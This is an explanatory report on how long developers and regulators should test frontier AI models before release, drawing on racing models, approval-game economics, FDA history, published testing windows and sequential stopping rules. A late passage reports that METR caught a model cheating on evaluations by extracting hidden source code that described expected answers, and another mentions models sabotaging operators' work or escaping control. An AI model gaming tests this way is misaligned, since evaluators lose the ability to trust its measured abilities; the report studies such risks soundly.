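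A firm wants to continue as long as further development raises its profits by a larger percentage than the hazard. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the leading firm stops between two limits. The lower limit is where a firm would stop if its rival had made no progress. The upper limit is where a firm would stop if it was level with its rival and wrongly believed that the rival had just stopped. Neither firm goes past the upper limit, because a firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and prefer to stop too.

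The limits can still allow a great deal of risk. In one of the paper's examples, the firms divide a prize that grows as technology advances. If they always split it equally, they stop after running a 22% chance of disaster. If the more advanced firm gets a moderately larger share, the two limits correspond to chances of 44% and 78%, and in the equilibrium that the authors calculate, both firms go to the upper one. (The percentages follow from the hazard formula in the example.)

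This gets worse when a firm learns only after a long delay that its rival has stopped, because the firm that stops first falls behind while the danger continues. Racing until disaster strikes can then be an equilibrium, though not the only one. If firms learn quickly and profits and risk meet certain conditions, the firms exceed the upper limit only by an amount roughly proportional to the delay.

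The outcome also depends on whether each firm trusts its rival to stop under any circumstances. If a firm thinks its rival very likely never will, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With moderate trust, rational firms may either stop together or race forever. With high trust, one firm is willing to stop first, and two rational firms are unlikely to race forever.

Faster news about a rival does not always help when trust is limited, because it also makes it less risky to wait for proof that the rival has stopped. In one numerical example, each firm gives only an 8% chance that its rival is rational, and disaster arrives after one unit of time on average if the race continues. The firms can agree to stop together if news takes more than about 2.3 units to arrive. If it takes between 0.6 and 2.3 units, every equilibrium is a race to disaster, because each firm would rather wait and check. Below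 0.6 units, a firm is willing to stop first. Such low trust can be enough because the race is so dangerous in this example.

The danger may also continue after development stops, for instance if existing models remain hazardous. Fudenberg and Koh show that in this case the hazard's growth rate, rather than its level, restrains the firms. Raising the hazard by the same amount at every stage makes the race longer, because a firm that already faces a severe risk has less future profit to protect.

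### Pausing instead of stopping

In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stops can never start again. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets firms pause, slow down and resume. In this model, safety research advances at a fixed speed s, which is less than the top speed of development, 1. There is danger only while the leading firm's capabilities exceed the level that safety research can handle, so the danger continues during a pause until safety research catches up.

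Let a be the rate at which a firm's profit grows with its own capabilities, and d the rate at which it shrinks with its rival's. The outcome depends on how the hazard of racing, suitably averaged, compares with two cutoffs:

| Hazard | What the firms can sustain |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − s)(a − d) | Racing only |
| Between the two cutoffs | Either racing or keeping pace with safety |
| Above (1 − s)a | Keeping pace, but not racing at every stage |

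The lower cutoff uses a − d because two firms that race together each gain from their own progress and lose from the other's. If the hazard is below this cutoff, both would rather race than keep pace with safety. The upper cutoff uses a alone because a firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing gives up gains and gets nothing in return. Between the cutoffs, both firms would prefer that they both keep pace with safety, but neither can achieve this by slowing down alone. Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs, which makes cooperation easier.

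The paper also considers firms that develop models internally before releasing them. A firm can then race in secret, and by the time its rival notices, it has a lead that the rival cannot close. At intermediate hazards, keeping pace is possible only if the lag between development and release is short enough. With the paper's example values for profits and discounting, lowering a constant hazard from 0.9 to 0.6 cuts the longest tolerable lag by about 86%. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an outside evaluator such as METR, working inside each company, could shorten the lag by reporting on internal progress.

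The two papers explain cooperation differently. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stops reassures its rival because it cannot undo the stop. In the later paper, the threat of a renewed race can keep both firms cooperating. Neither paper addresses how long a developer should test a finished model. They are relevant to testing mainly because two developers who want to agree on longer testing face a similar problem. Each needs credible evidence that the other has not released its model early.

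### "A rival will release anyway"

Developers may also argue that withholding a model will prevent little harm if a rival is about to release an equally dangerous one. In the stopping rule, this argument is a claim about H, which should count only the harm that a release adds.

The argument is strongest for misuse. Someone who wants help with a weapon needs only one model that will give it, so a second may add little harm. Suppose, as before, that an unsafe model would do $200 million of harm a day for 100 days. If the rival's model has the same failure and a 5% chance of release each day, it will be out in about 20 days on average. The developer's release adds only the harm done before the rival's release, or about $4 billion instead of $20 billion.

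But a rival that tests its model might find the failure. If the rival's tests are as good as the developer's, they have a 10% chance per day of exposing the failure, compared with a 5% chance per day that the rival releases the model. The rival would then find the failure first two-thirds of the time and withhold the model. So even if rivals usually release safe models, it may be mostly false that they will release unsafe ones, which are the only models that matter for H.

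| Rival's model | Harm added by an unsafe release ($ billions) | Days of testing |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 20 | 30 |
| Same failure, released regardless | 4 | 14 |
| Same failure, but the rival's tests may catch it | 14 | 27 |

The table keeps b at $5 million, leaving out the first-mover advantage, so the difference comes only from H.

For other dangers, such as a model sabotaging its operator's work or escaping control, a rival's release does not reduce the risk a developer adds by releasing its own unsafe model, because each unsafe model is a separate chance of disaster.

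Sometimes a second early release only moves the harm from one company to another. In the model of Choi and colleagues, both firms serve the same fixed group of users, so the release exposes some users to the developer's model instead of the rival's. Total expected harm in that period stays the same if the two models are equally risky and falls if the developer's is safer. A user who moves from an untested model with a p of 5% to one with 17 clean days of testing faces about a fifth of the risk. The argument can therefore support releasing a tested model to compete with a dangerous one, but it gives little support to skipping the tests.

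The prediction can also be self-fulfilling. Two developers may each release because they expect the other to, even though both might have waited if each had expected the other to wait.

### Safety policies that depend on rivals

Some developers' safety policies account for competition. OpenAI last updated its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which is its policy for severe risks, on April 15, 2025. In a post about the change, *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company said it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective". Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause.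 When OpenAI later published a separate document on legal requirements, it described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach.

The clause applies only after a rival has released a model. In the running example, the $300 million is already lost by then and b has fallen back to $5 million, so the developer has less reason to hurry than before. The only good reason left for relaxing a requirement is that a release would now add less harm. OpenAI's check on overall risk is roughly the right test, but the company would carry it out itself while it had a commercial interest in the result.

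GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic originally committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic changed this policy in February 2026. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of what others do from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told TIME that unilateral commitments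 made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Anthropic's reasoning assumes that a pause would not lead rivals to pause too. In *Racing to Ruin*, the rival's response depends on the danger. When the hazard is low compared with the profits from further development, the rival continues regardless. When the hazard is high, a rival that sees a permanent stop wants to stop as well, so a developer that gives up the option of stopping first could remove the one step that would end the race. Anthropic's old commitment, however, was to pause only temporarily, which a rival would have less reason to match.

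The new policy also includes commitments that take effect when Anthropic is confident that other relevant developers are following the industry-wide recommendations. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), dated July 8, still listed the appendix that sets them out. These commitments resemble the behaviour of firms that will slow down only if their rivals do, and both depend on knowing what rivals are doing. A rival's public releases show little about what it is building internally, so Anthropic could not be confident from those alone. The company wrote that the best way to put its recommendations into practice is probably for third parties to oversee all the relevant developers and judge whether their safety arguments are adequate.

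## Regulators who set the standard for release

In most of the examples so far, one decision maker paid for the tests and also decided on release. An approval system separates these jobs. The developer pays for the tests and wants the model released, while the regulator reads the results and decides. Either can thwart the other, because the developer can stop testing and the regulator can refuse approval.

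### When one side pays and the other decides

In *Research and the Approval Process*, Henry and Ottaviani (2019) divide Wald's problem between two players. An informer, such as a drug company or an AI developer, pays for research that everyone can see and earns the same amount from approval whether the product is good or bad. An evaluator, such as a regulator, gains from approving a good product and loses from approving a bad one. The benchmark is Wald's solution for a single planner who pays for the research and counts both players' gains and losses.

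The outcome depends on what each player can promise:

- Under informer authority, the informer can apply only once, and the evaluator must then approve or reject for good.
- Without commitment, the evaluator can respond to any application by asking for more research.
- Under evaluator commitment, the evaluator announces a standard before research starts and keeps to it.

American drug regulation has gone through all three. In the early 20th century, doctors could decline to endorse a drug but could not demand more research. In 1938, after a medicine containing a toxic solvent killed about 106 people, Congress required companies to submit safety data to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA gradually gained the power to ask for more data. After the thalidomide disaster, a 1962 law let the agency set standards in advance.

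In this example, releasing a safe model is again worth $100 million to society, and releasing an unsafe one costs society $400 million. The developer earns $50 million either way, so everyone else gains $50 million or loses $450 million. A regulator who counts only the payoff to everyone else breaks even at a p of 10%, whereas society breaks even at 20%. The prior is 30%, evidence arrives continuously, and there is no discounting, so the regulator loses nothing by waiting. The table compares two prices for the amount of testing that typically moves the odds towards the truth by a factor of 2.7. Each cell gives the p at which the model is approved, the p at which testing ends without approval, and the expected value to society in millions of dollars.

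| Arrangement | Evidence costs $5 million | Evidence costs $40 million |
|---|---|---|
| Single planner | 1.3%, 93%, value 48 | 9.5%, 41%, value 4.7 |
| Developer applies once | 10%, 89%, value 30 | 10%, 41%, value 4.7 |
| Regulator commits to a standard | 0.3%, 80%, value 44 | 7.7%, 36%, value 3.6 |
| Regulator can always ask for more | No testing, value 0 | No testing, value 0 |

A developer who can apply only once stops testing as soon as p falls to 10%, because the regulator is then just willing to approve. This is a poor result when evidence is easy to gather, because a little more testing would prevent many mistakes. A regulator who commits to a standard demands much stronger evidence. Approval is then harder to reach, so the developer gives up sooner, but society still does better.

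When evidence is expensive, the stricter standard does more harm than good. The regulator does not pay for the tests and ignores the developer's profit, so it requires too much evidence, and the developer abandons models that deserved more testing. A single application gives almost the same result as the planner would choose. The two arrangements are about equally good when the evidence costs $20 million. Above about $43 million, the planner would release the model at a p higher than 10%, so the regulator's standard is too strict even under a single application.

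The last row shows the danger of a regulator who cannot commit. Whenever the developer applies, the regulator can gain by requesting one more test at the developer's expense. The developer foresees this and never starts testing. With discounting, the regulator would eventually approve some models, but Henry and Ottaviani prove that both would still do better if the regulator could commit.

Discounting also strengthens the case for informer authority. If the discount rate is high enough, informer authority is better than evaluator commitment, however little the research costs.

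Informer authority doesn't justify letting developers approve their own models, because the evaluator can still refuse. The evaluator approves only if it expects not to lose by doing so. In the early drug market, doctors could play the evaluator's role for their patients. An AI developer's customers are poorly suited to that role, because much of the harm from an unsafe model may fall on other people.

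The result also depends on the regulator ignoring the developer's costs and profits. A regulator who also counts these and can commit to a standard should keep control of the decision. When the developer has a lot to gain, this regulator may set an especially strict standard to discourage wasteful testing, or block testing if a product looks unpromising. The FDA has a similar power to block human trials. It put 8.9% of the 1,410 applications it received in 2013 on hold, and later allowed about half of those to proceed.

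### Relaxing the standard during testing

If the regulator slightly relaxed a fixed standard when the developer was about to give up, testing would continue and both sides could gain. *Experimentation and Approval Mechanisms* (McClellan, 2022) derives the best rule for a regulator who can adjust the standard in this way.

The standard stays fixed until the evidence becomes bad enough for the developer to consider quitting. From then on, each time the evidence reaches a new low, the regulator relaxes the standard just enough to keep the developer testing. The regulator never tightens the standard, even if later results are good. Testing ends when the product meets the current standard or when the evidence is so poor that relaxing the standard further would not be worthwhile.

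In the example above, suppose the evidence costs $20 million and the regulator at first requires a p of 4.5%. The developer would give up when p reached 46%. The regulator can keep the developer testing by relaxing the standard to 5% if p reaches 48%, to 6% at 51%, and to 10% at 60%. At that point the regulator would only break even from approval, so testing ends.

Slow approvals are therefore wrong more often. If p never rises above 46%, an approved model has a 4.5% chance of being unsafe. If p comes close to 60% before the results improve, the chance is nearly 10%. Wald's fixed thresholds do not have this effect. In Chernoff's problem the required confidence also falls over time, but late mistakes tend to do little damage. In McClellan's model late mistakes are as harmful as early ones, and the regulator accepts more late mistakes to keep the developer producing evidence.

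The developer may also know more about the product than the regulator does. McClellan finds that the regulator may offer a fast track to developers who say they are confident. These developers start with an easier standard, but if the evidence falls to a set failure point, the standard becomes stricter. A developer with private doubts expects to reach that point more often, so it has less reason to pretend to be confident. Expensive testing can help the regulator because it discourages developers who expect to fail.

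The FDA's fast-track programme, which began in 1988, has some of these features. Companies apply before clinical trials start, and a drug can lose fast-track status after poor results. McClellan also cites the FDA's 2018 decision to relax its criteria for Alzheimer's trials after many drugs had failed. That example fits less closely, because the earlier failures involved different drugs.

The case for relaxing a standard for AI depends on whether the developer would otherwise give up. When evidence costs $5 million in the example, the developer does not give up until p reaches 80%, even though approval requires a p of 0.3%. A company that has trained an expensive model and expects large profits from it is unlikely to abandon it over the price of another test. A regulator who relaxes the standard for such a company gets more wrongful approvals and little extra evidence.

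Testing costs also differ between companies. In *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas*, Carpenter and Ting study a regulator who can veto applications from better-informed firms. When testing is short, wrongful approvals are more likely for large firms, which can test more cheaply, and wrongful rejections are concentrated among small ones. When testing is long, the pattern reverses.

### How strict should the standard be?

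Drug regulators have to weigh the risk of approving a bad product against the risk of delaying or rejecting a good one. Trials conventionally use a 2.5% threshold, so an ineffective drug has at most a 2.5% chance of passing. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, calculated that the best threshold is 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer.

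*Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015), an earlier version of the analysis, gives results for 25 diseases. It assumes a new drug is equally likely to be effective or to do nothing except cause side effects. The loss from rejecting an effective drug depends on the severity of the disease, measured from deaths and disability on a scale from 0 to 1. The loss from approving an ineffective drug is 0.07 per patient for every disease, based on the average harm from medical treatment. Montazerhodjat and Lo chose the trial size and approval threshold together to minimise the expected loss.

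| Disease | Severity | Best threshold | Patients in each half of the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 1,027 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 1,300 |
| Ischemic heart disease | 0.12 | 3.3% | 2,028 |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% | 2,387 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 2,414 |

These thresholds are error rates before the trial, not values of p after it. For pancreatic cancer, a wrongful rejection is about ten times as harmful as a wrongful approval, so the regulator should approve a drug unless the chance that it is useless exceeds a break-even probability of about 91%. For prostate cancer, the break-even probability is about 42%.

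The calculation treats delay as a loss that grows with the size of the trial. Every extra 1,000 patients in each half adds a loss equal to 4% of the loss from rejecting an effective drug, because all patients have to wait longer for the drug. This is one reason the best trial for pancreatic cancer is less than half the size of the one for prostate cancer.

The exact percentages depend on strong simplifying assumptions, including that all drugs have equal side effects and that the benefit can be only one size. They also do not carry over to AI, because a useless drug mainly harms the people who take it, whereas an unsafe AI model could harm millions who never use it. But the calculation shows that one threshold cannot suit every product. An AI regulator needs to estimate H and b for each model before choosing how low p must be.

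Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, applies similar reasoning to AI. The regulator compares the expected loss from wrongly blocking a system with the expected loss from wrongly allowing it. If the ratio of the first to the second is low enough, the regulator should block the system, and if it is high enough, allow it. In between, the regulator should wait and monitor, for example in a regulatory sandbox, which permits trials of limited length and scale. The size of this middle range depends on how well the available science distinguishes dangerous systems from safe ones. People who think it can't distinguish them at all see no reason to wait, so they will disagree about approval whenever they disagree about which mistake is worse.

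### Why agencies wait

An agency may not weigh these losses as society would. *Protection without Capture* (Carpenter, 2004) describes drug approval as a repeated optimal stopping problem for an agency that learns over time and faces changing political pressure. Some groups of patients are better organised than others, so the weight the agency gives to delay depends partly on who complains.

Waiting also gives an agency time to collect information, consult experts and protect its reputation. The victims of a harmful drug may be easy to identify, while patients who would have benefited from an earlier approval are harder to find. The agency may therefore give more weight to H than to b in the stopping rule. From the 1970s to the 1990s, the FDA's critics mostly accused it of approving drugs too slowly, not of rejecting them.

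Congress responded in 1992 with a law that set deadlines for FDA reviews and charged drug companies fees to pay for more staff. The deadline is six months for priority drugs and, since 1997, ten months for most others. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, found that approvals clustered just before the deadlines. These drugs later had more safety problems, including market withdrawals and severe warnings.

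A missed deadline is visible immediately, but the effects of a poor decision may take years to appear. According to Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008), Carpenter thought the main penalty for missing a single deadline was criticism from investors, analysts and patient groups. The 2012 study also found signs that deadlines cut short the final discussions in which the agency decides what to tell doctors about a drug's risks.

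This evidence is observational. Drugs that are hard to judge could take longer to review and also cause more trouble later, even without a deadline. Carpenter and colleagues used matching to compare similar drugs, which reduces this problem but cannot remove it. They also accept that deadlines may do more good than harm if useful drugs reach patients much sooner. Carpenter recommended giving the agency more staff and paying attention to the quality of its reviews as well as their speed.

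### Standards, waiting periods and review windows

A regulator can control evidence or time. The 30-day example, in which clean tests lower p from 5% to about 0.26%, shows the difference.

An evidence standard might require a p of 0.26%. A developer who doubled the detection rate could meet it in 15 days, which gives developers a reason to improve their tests, but the regulator has to check the claimed detection rate. If the standard requires only 30 clean days, a developer can meet it with weak tests.

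A minimum waiting period of 30 days delays release but does not ensure that the developer tests the model. If the developer runs no tests, p stays at 5%, and society loses about $140 million of benefit and gets no evidence in return. The waiting period does make testing cheaper, because the developer has to wait anyway and another test adds only the money spent on it. A developer who would pay for the harm has good reason to test throughout, but one who would not may still run no tests. A waiting period that applies to every developer can also reduce pre-emption.

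A maximum review window protects the developer from a regulator who keeps waiting. Its effect on safety depends on what happens when the window closes. If approval is automatic after ten days, p is 1.9%, and the expected harm is about $380 million instead of $50 million. Automatic refusal avoids that risk but can block a safe model because the regulator was slow. Even when the regulator still has to decide, the FDA's experience suggests that decisions made just before a deadline deserve extra scrutiny.

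The regulator can combine these rules, for example by setting an evidence standard and promising a decision within ten days of receiving results that meet it. The developer then controls how quickly the evidence arrives, and the regulator cannot keep asking for more.

### Can a waiting period make models worse?

Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, concludes that a compulsory wait lowers the quality of released models. In the paper's model, two firms develop AI systems that get better and safer with time, but the first to release gets a larger share of the market. With a first-mover share of 70% and the paper's other example values, competition leads to release at time 0.38, when quality is 32% of its maximum. The best release time for society is 2.64. A minimum quality standard can achieve this by preventing firms from releasing earlier.

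Under a waiting period, a firm announces that its system is finished, stops developing it, and releases it after the wait. Qi argues that firms would announce earlier by the length of the wait, and so release at the same time as before but with a worse system. With a wait of 0.19, for example, quality would fall from 32% to 17% of its maximum.

The paper's equations do not lead to this result. The wait postpones profits by the same amount whether a firm goes first or second, so it multiplies both profits by the same discount factor, which cancels when the firm compares them. Firms therefore announce at 0.38, as they did without the rule, and release at 0.57 with unchanged quality. In the example, society is slightly better off because the wait postpones these early releases, which do more harm than good.

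Quality could still fall if something else fixed the release date. A developer might need to release before a rival in another country that has no waiting period, or before a large customer chooses its supplier. Each day in review would then leave one less day for development.

Even in that case, Qi's conclusion holds only if development freezes at submission. Qi acknowledges that a longer wait leads to a better system if the developer can keep improving it during the wait. But a freeze also ensures that the regulator tests the same version that the public will use, an advantage this comparison leaves out.

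The conclusion also requires that nobody learns anything during the review. In the paper's main model, quality depends only on development time, so testing provides no new information. In the 30-day example, suppose the developer submits its AI model too early, and the initial p is 8% instead of 5%. After 30 clean days of review, p is about 0.4%, far below the 5% it would have been if the developer had finished the model properly and released it untested. Qi accepts that the benefit of a review that separates good systems from bad ones could outweigh the loss of quality.

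### American and European rules in 2026

In June 2026 a US executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading AI models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) explains that the order says it does not create a licensing requirement. The order limits the access period but sets no minimum wait and no standard of evidence that a model must meet.

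A month of government access is as long as the test campaign in the 30-day example, but p would fall as much only if government testers exposed failures as quickly. They would learn little by repeating tests that the developer had already run. Access is most useful if the government can look for failures that the developer's tests cannot expose. If the developer runs its own tests at the same time, government access need not delay the release.

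On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which stayed off the market for 19 days, until July 1. Such an order does not by itself determine how long the withdrawal will last or what evidence will end it. Unless the government announces those terms beforehand, developers face something like Henry and Ottaviani's regulator without commitment, who can always ask for more evidence. An emergency may justify acting without a standard, but developers who expect more such orders cannot tell which tests would be worth running.

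The EU's AI Act relies more on evidence. Qi describes its extra duties for developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, a category that covers models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. These developers must carry out adversarial evaluations, in which testers try to make the model misbehave, and report serious incidents. The duties require developers to collect evidence and reduce risks, but they set no value of p that a model must reach, impose no waiting period, and do not require a regulator to approve each model before release. Qi's description of the Act as a minimum quality standard therefore does not fit them well.

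The Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as some used in hiring or medicine, are closer to an evidence standard, because developers must show that a system meets the requirements before selling it. An amendment in July 2026 postponed these rules to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). European standards bodies have also been late in writing the technical details. Qi points out that a standard nobody can define precisely may work as a delay instead, because developers have to wait without knowing what they must prove.

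## How testing of frontier models ends in practice

Neither the American nor the European rules set a value of p that a model must reach before release, so developers mostly decide for themselves when to stop testing. Their decision sets the evaluation window, the time internal or outside testers have with a model before the release decision. Some testers now use formal stopping rules within that window, but these rules don't account for the loss from a mistake or a day's delay.

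### How long testers have

miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collected the durations that developers and outside testers have made public. An AI model did the research and miclchen spot-checked it. The table shows a selection. The last row comes from METR (2026), a non-profit group that evaluates frontier models.

| Model | Release | Outside tester | Time with the model |
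|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Recruited experts | About 2.5 months |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days or three weeks (accounts differ) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Less than a week |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
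| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | METR | 10 business days |

Some testing durations are missing even for well-documented models. OpenAI began recruiting experts to test GPT-4 about seven months before its launch in March 2023, but did not state how long they had access. Apollo Research received its first version of Claude Opus 4.6 twelve days before launch and has indicated that it had less time than that to test, but the system card does not include a figure. miclchen left out many other models because nobody had published a duration, so the table may not be representative.

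In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that testers found some dangerous capabilities only two months into testing. If a failure takes 60 days to find on average, eight days of testing will find it about 12% of the time. Automated tests may have raised the detection rate since then, but a developer would need evidence that they find the same kinds of failure.

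The table only partly matches the report. The experts who tested GPT-4o worked with a series of unfinished versions, while METR usually tests a nearly finished model, so their testing windows are not directly comparable. METR's own windows grew from about a week in early 2025 to three weeks for GPT-5, then fell to two weeks for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November, so they have not steadily shortened.

Most of these testing periods are shorter than published guidance recommends. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. A 2025 standard called AEF-1 says that evaluators often need at least that long for substantially novel systems. METR received GPT-5 exactly 20 business days before release but finished its work in three weeks.

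In the 30-day example, three clean days lower p from 5% to 3.8%, eight lower it to 2.3%, and 20 lower it to 0.7%. But outside testers rarely provide all the evidence. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 says that the company ran most of the evaluations itself and that outside testers' findings contribute to its launch decisions. A short window for outside testing therefore matters most for failures that the developer's own tests would miss.

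The choice of what to test matters as much as the time available. METR used its ten days with Claude Opus 5.5 to run five tasks, mainly to judge whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. It did not try to assess the model's alignment, so its results help little in estimating the chance that the model has bad goals.

Extra testing time may not help if the measurement is unreliable. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate of the model's abilities depended heavily on how METR counted such attempts. Running the same tasks for another month would have reduced the random error but would not have settled how to count them.

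Developers could also bring in outside evaluators before a release date approaches. On November 16, 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, for a first phase of evaluations inside the company. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of chief executive Sam Altman's earlier pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees.

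### Stopping when an estimate is precise enough

In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) released Optstop, software for ending test runs early. AISI says some evaluations now use hundreds of millions of tokens, the pieces of text a model processes, while rapid release cycles leave less time to run them.

Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, describes the method. After each batch of runs, the software calculates a 97% credible interval, a range that contains the true success rate with 97% probability according to the statistical model. If the interval runs from θ₁ to θ₂, sampling stops when

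θ₂ − θ₁ < δ

where δ is the precision the tester wants. A δ of 0.05 means an estimate within about 2.5 percentage points either way. The software applies this rule both to repeated runs of a single question and to the whole set of questions, so it can drop a question once the answer is clear and spend the remaining runs elsewhere.

Some intervals would take too many runs to become that narrow. For these, the stabilisation rule fits a straight line to the most recent widths. The tester stops sampling if the line is nearly flat and the slopes calculated so far show no sign of a faster decline. If neither rule applies, the tester completes the planned runs.

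When the success rate is below 1%, the software multiplies the interval's width by five as an extra precaution before comparing it with δ, so meeting a 5-point target requires an interval narrower than 1 percentage point. The stabilisation rule also becomes five times as strict. In a simplified calculation with a uniform prior, a model that never succeeds at a dangerous task would meet the 5-point target after about 70 attempts without the multiplier and about 350 with it. The extra attempts help, but a model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts on average would still have a 70% chance of failing all 350.

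Pilditch tested the software in nine settings, combining three kinds of score with low, medium and high performance. Each setting had about 2,000 planned runs. The software recorded when it would have stopped but let every run finish, so Pilditch could compare the shortened results directly with the full ones. With savings of 57% to 97%, scores changed by an average of only 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1, and by at most 0.022. Savings were greatest for continuous scores, because each one carries more information than a pass or a fail.

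These results provide little evidence about rare dangerous successes. The tests covered mathematics, science, general knowledge and writing, and the lowest success rate was about 5%, so the extra caution never took effect. Pilditch tested that caution separately, at a range of controlled success rates. The rule guarantees a narrow interval, but the true value can still lie outside it. In another simulation, intervals that should have contained the true value 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time.

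### Why repeated looks can mislead

Testers who watch results arrive need a method that allows for this. Suppose a new model and its predecessor are equally likely to give harmful answers. A tester compares them after every batch of prompts, using an ordinary significance test at the 5% level, and stops at the first significant difference. The test has a 5% chance of a false finding if the tester looks once. The table in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* shows how quickly this grows:

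| Number of looks | Chance of at least one false finding |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |

Even if the old and new models are equally safe, a tester who checks the results often enough is certain to find a "significant" difference eventually, because each check gives random variation another chance to cross the significance threshold. In half of these false findings, the new model looks safer than the old one.

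Bayesian methods are less exposed to this problem because a posterior depends on the data and the prior, not on why the tester stopped. Pilditch gives this as one reason for using Bayesian methods in optstop. But *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) cites research showing that Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data, are unaffected by the choice of stopping rule only under specific conditions on the prior and hypotheses.

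Anytime-valid methods keep their stated error rates however often the tester looks. They treat testing as a bet. Suppose a developer claims that a model passes a certain kind of task at least 90% of the time. A tester starts with an imaginary $1 and bets against the claim. Each pass multiplies the money by 7/9, and each failure multiplies it by 3. If the true pass rate is exactly 90%, the average multiplier is

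0.9 × 7/9 + 0.1 × 3 = 1

If the pass rate is exactly 90%, the bet is fair, and the tester has at most a 5% chance of ever turning $1 into $20. If the pass rate is higher, the chance is lower. A tester who reaches $20 can therefore reject the claim that the pass rate is at least 90% at the 5% level, even after checking the total a thousand times. Failures on the first three tests are enough, since they bring the total to $27. The multipliers are likelihood ratios that compare a pass rate of 70% with one of 90%, so this is Wald's sequential probability ratio test with only one of its two limits.

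### What an audit can certify

Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, apply this method to audits in which the auditor chooses each test based on earlier results. The auditor looks for a failure mode, a group of inputs on which the system's average score falls below a chosen threshold. In the experiments, the group had to make up at least 5% of all inputs.

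The auditor makes two bets. Winning the first shows, with an error rate of at most 5%, that a failure mode exists, but winning the second shows only that this auditor's strategy did not settle on one. To conclude that the system has no failure mode, the auditor needs a strategy that would always eventually find one if it existed. In the experiments, auditors with weak strategies often passed systems that had a failure mode.

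An audit can end early only if the system fails, so safe systems take the longest to test, as they do in clean testing. The auditor sets a minimum number of observations in advance, and Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid method can do better than chance at passing a system before reaching that minimum. An auditor who already knew where to look needed as few as 15 to 25 observations to demonstrate a failure.

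A model's average score can hide poor performance in some categories. In one experiment, a language model extracted 28 categories of information about patients' social circumstances from clinical notes. It agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, above the auditor's threshold of 83%, but only 58% of the time in the worst category. An automated auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories. With the best of the betting methods, it needed fewer annotated examples to show the failure than any other approach except one that was given the weak categories beforehand.

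Many severe failures arise in situations that make up far less than 5% of inputs. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) addresses any type of failure that testers have not yet seen, however rare or common. It adapts a method for estimating how likely the next animal in a survey is to belong to an undiscovered species, treating each session with the AI system as an animal and each type of failure as a species.

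The method calculates an upper limit on the chance that the next session will contain a new type of failure. With 95% confidence, the true chance never exceeds this limit during testing. The developer can therefore check the limit after every session and stop testing once it falls below a chosen threshold.

The researchers tried this on about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, sorting the failures into 538 types. To certify that the chance of a new type was below 10%, they needed 3,045 sessions on average, each with a reliable label. They could reduce human labelling by using an AI judge and checking only some of its answers. One version needed 896 reliable labels but 8,943 sessions. At 200 human labels a day, labelling would take about four and a half days instead of 15. A developer that would lose a lot from delay would prefer the version with an AI judge if it could run the extra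 sessions in parallel.

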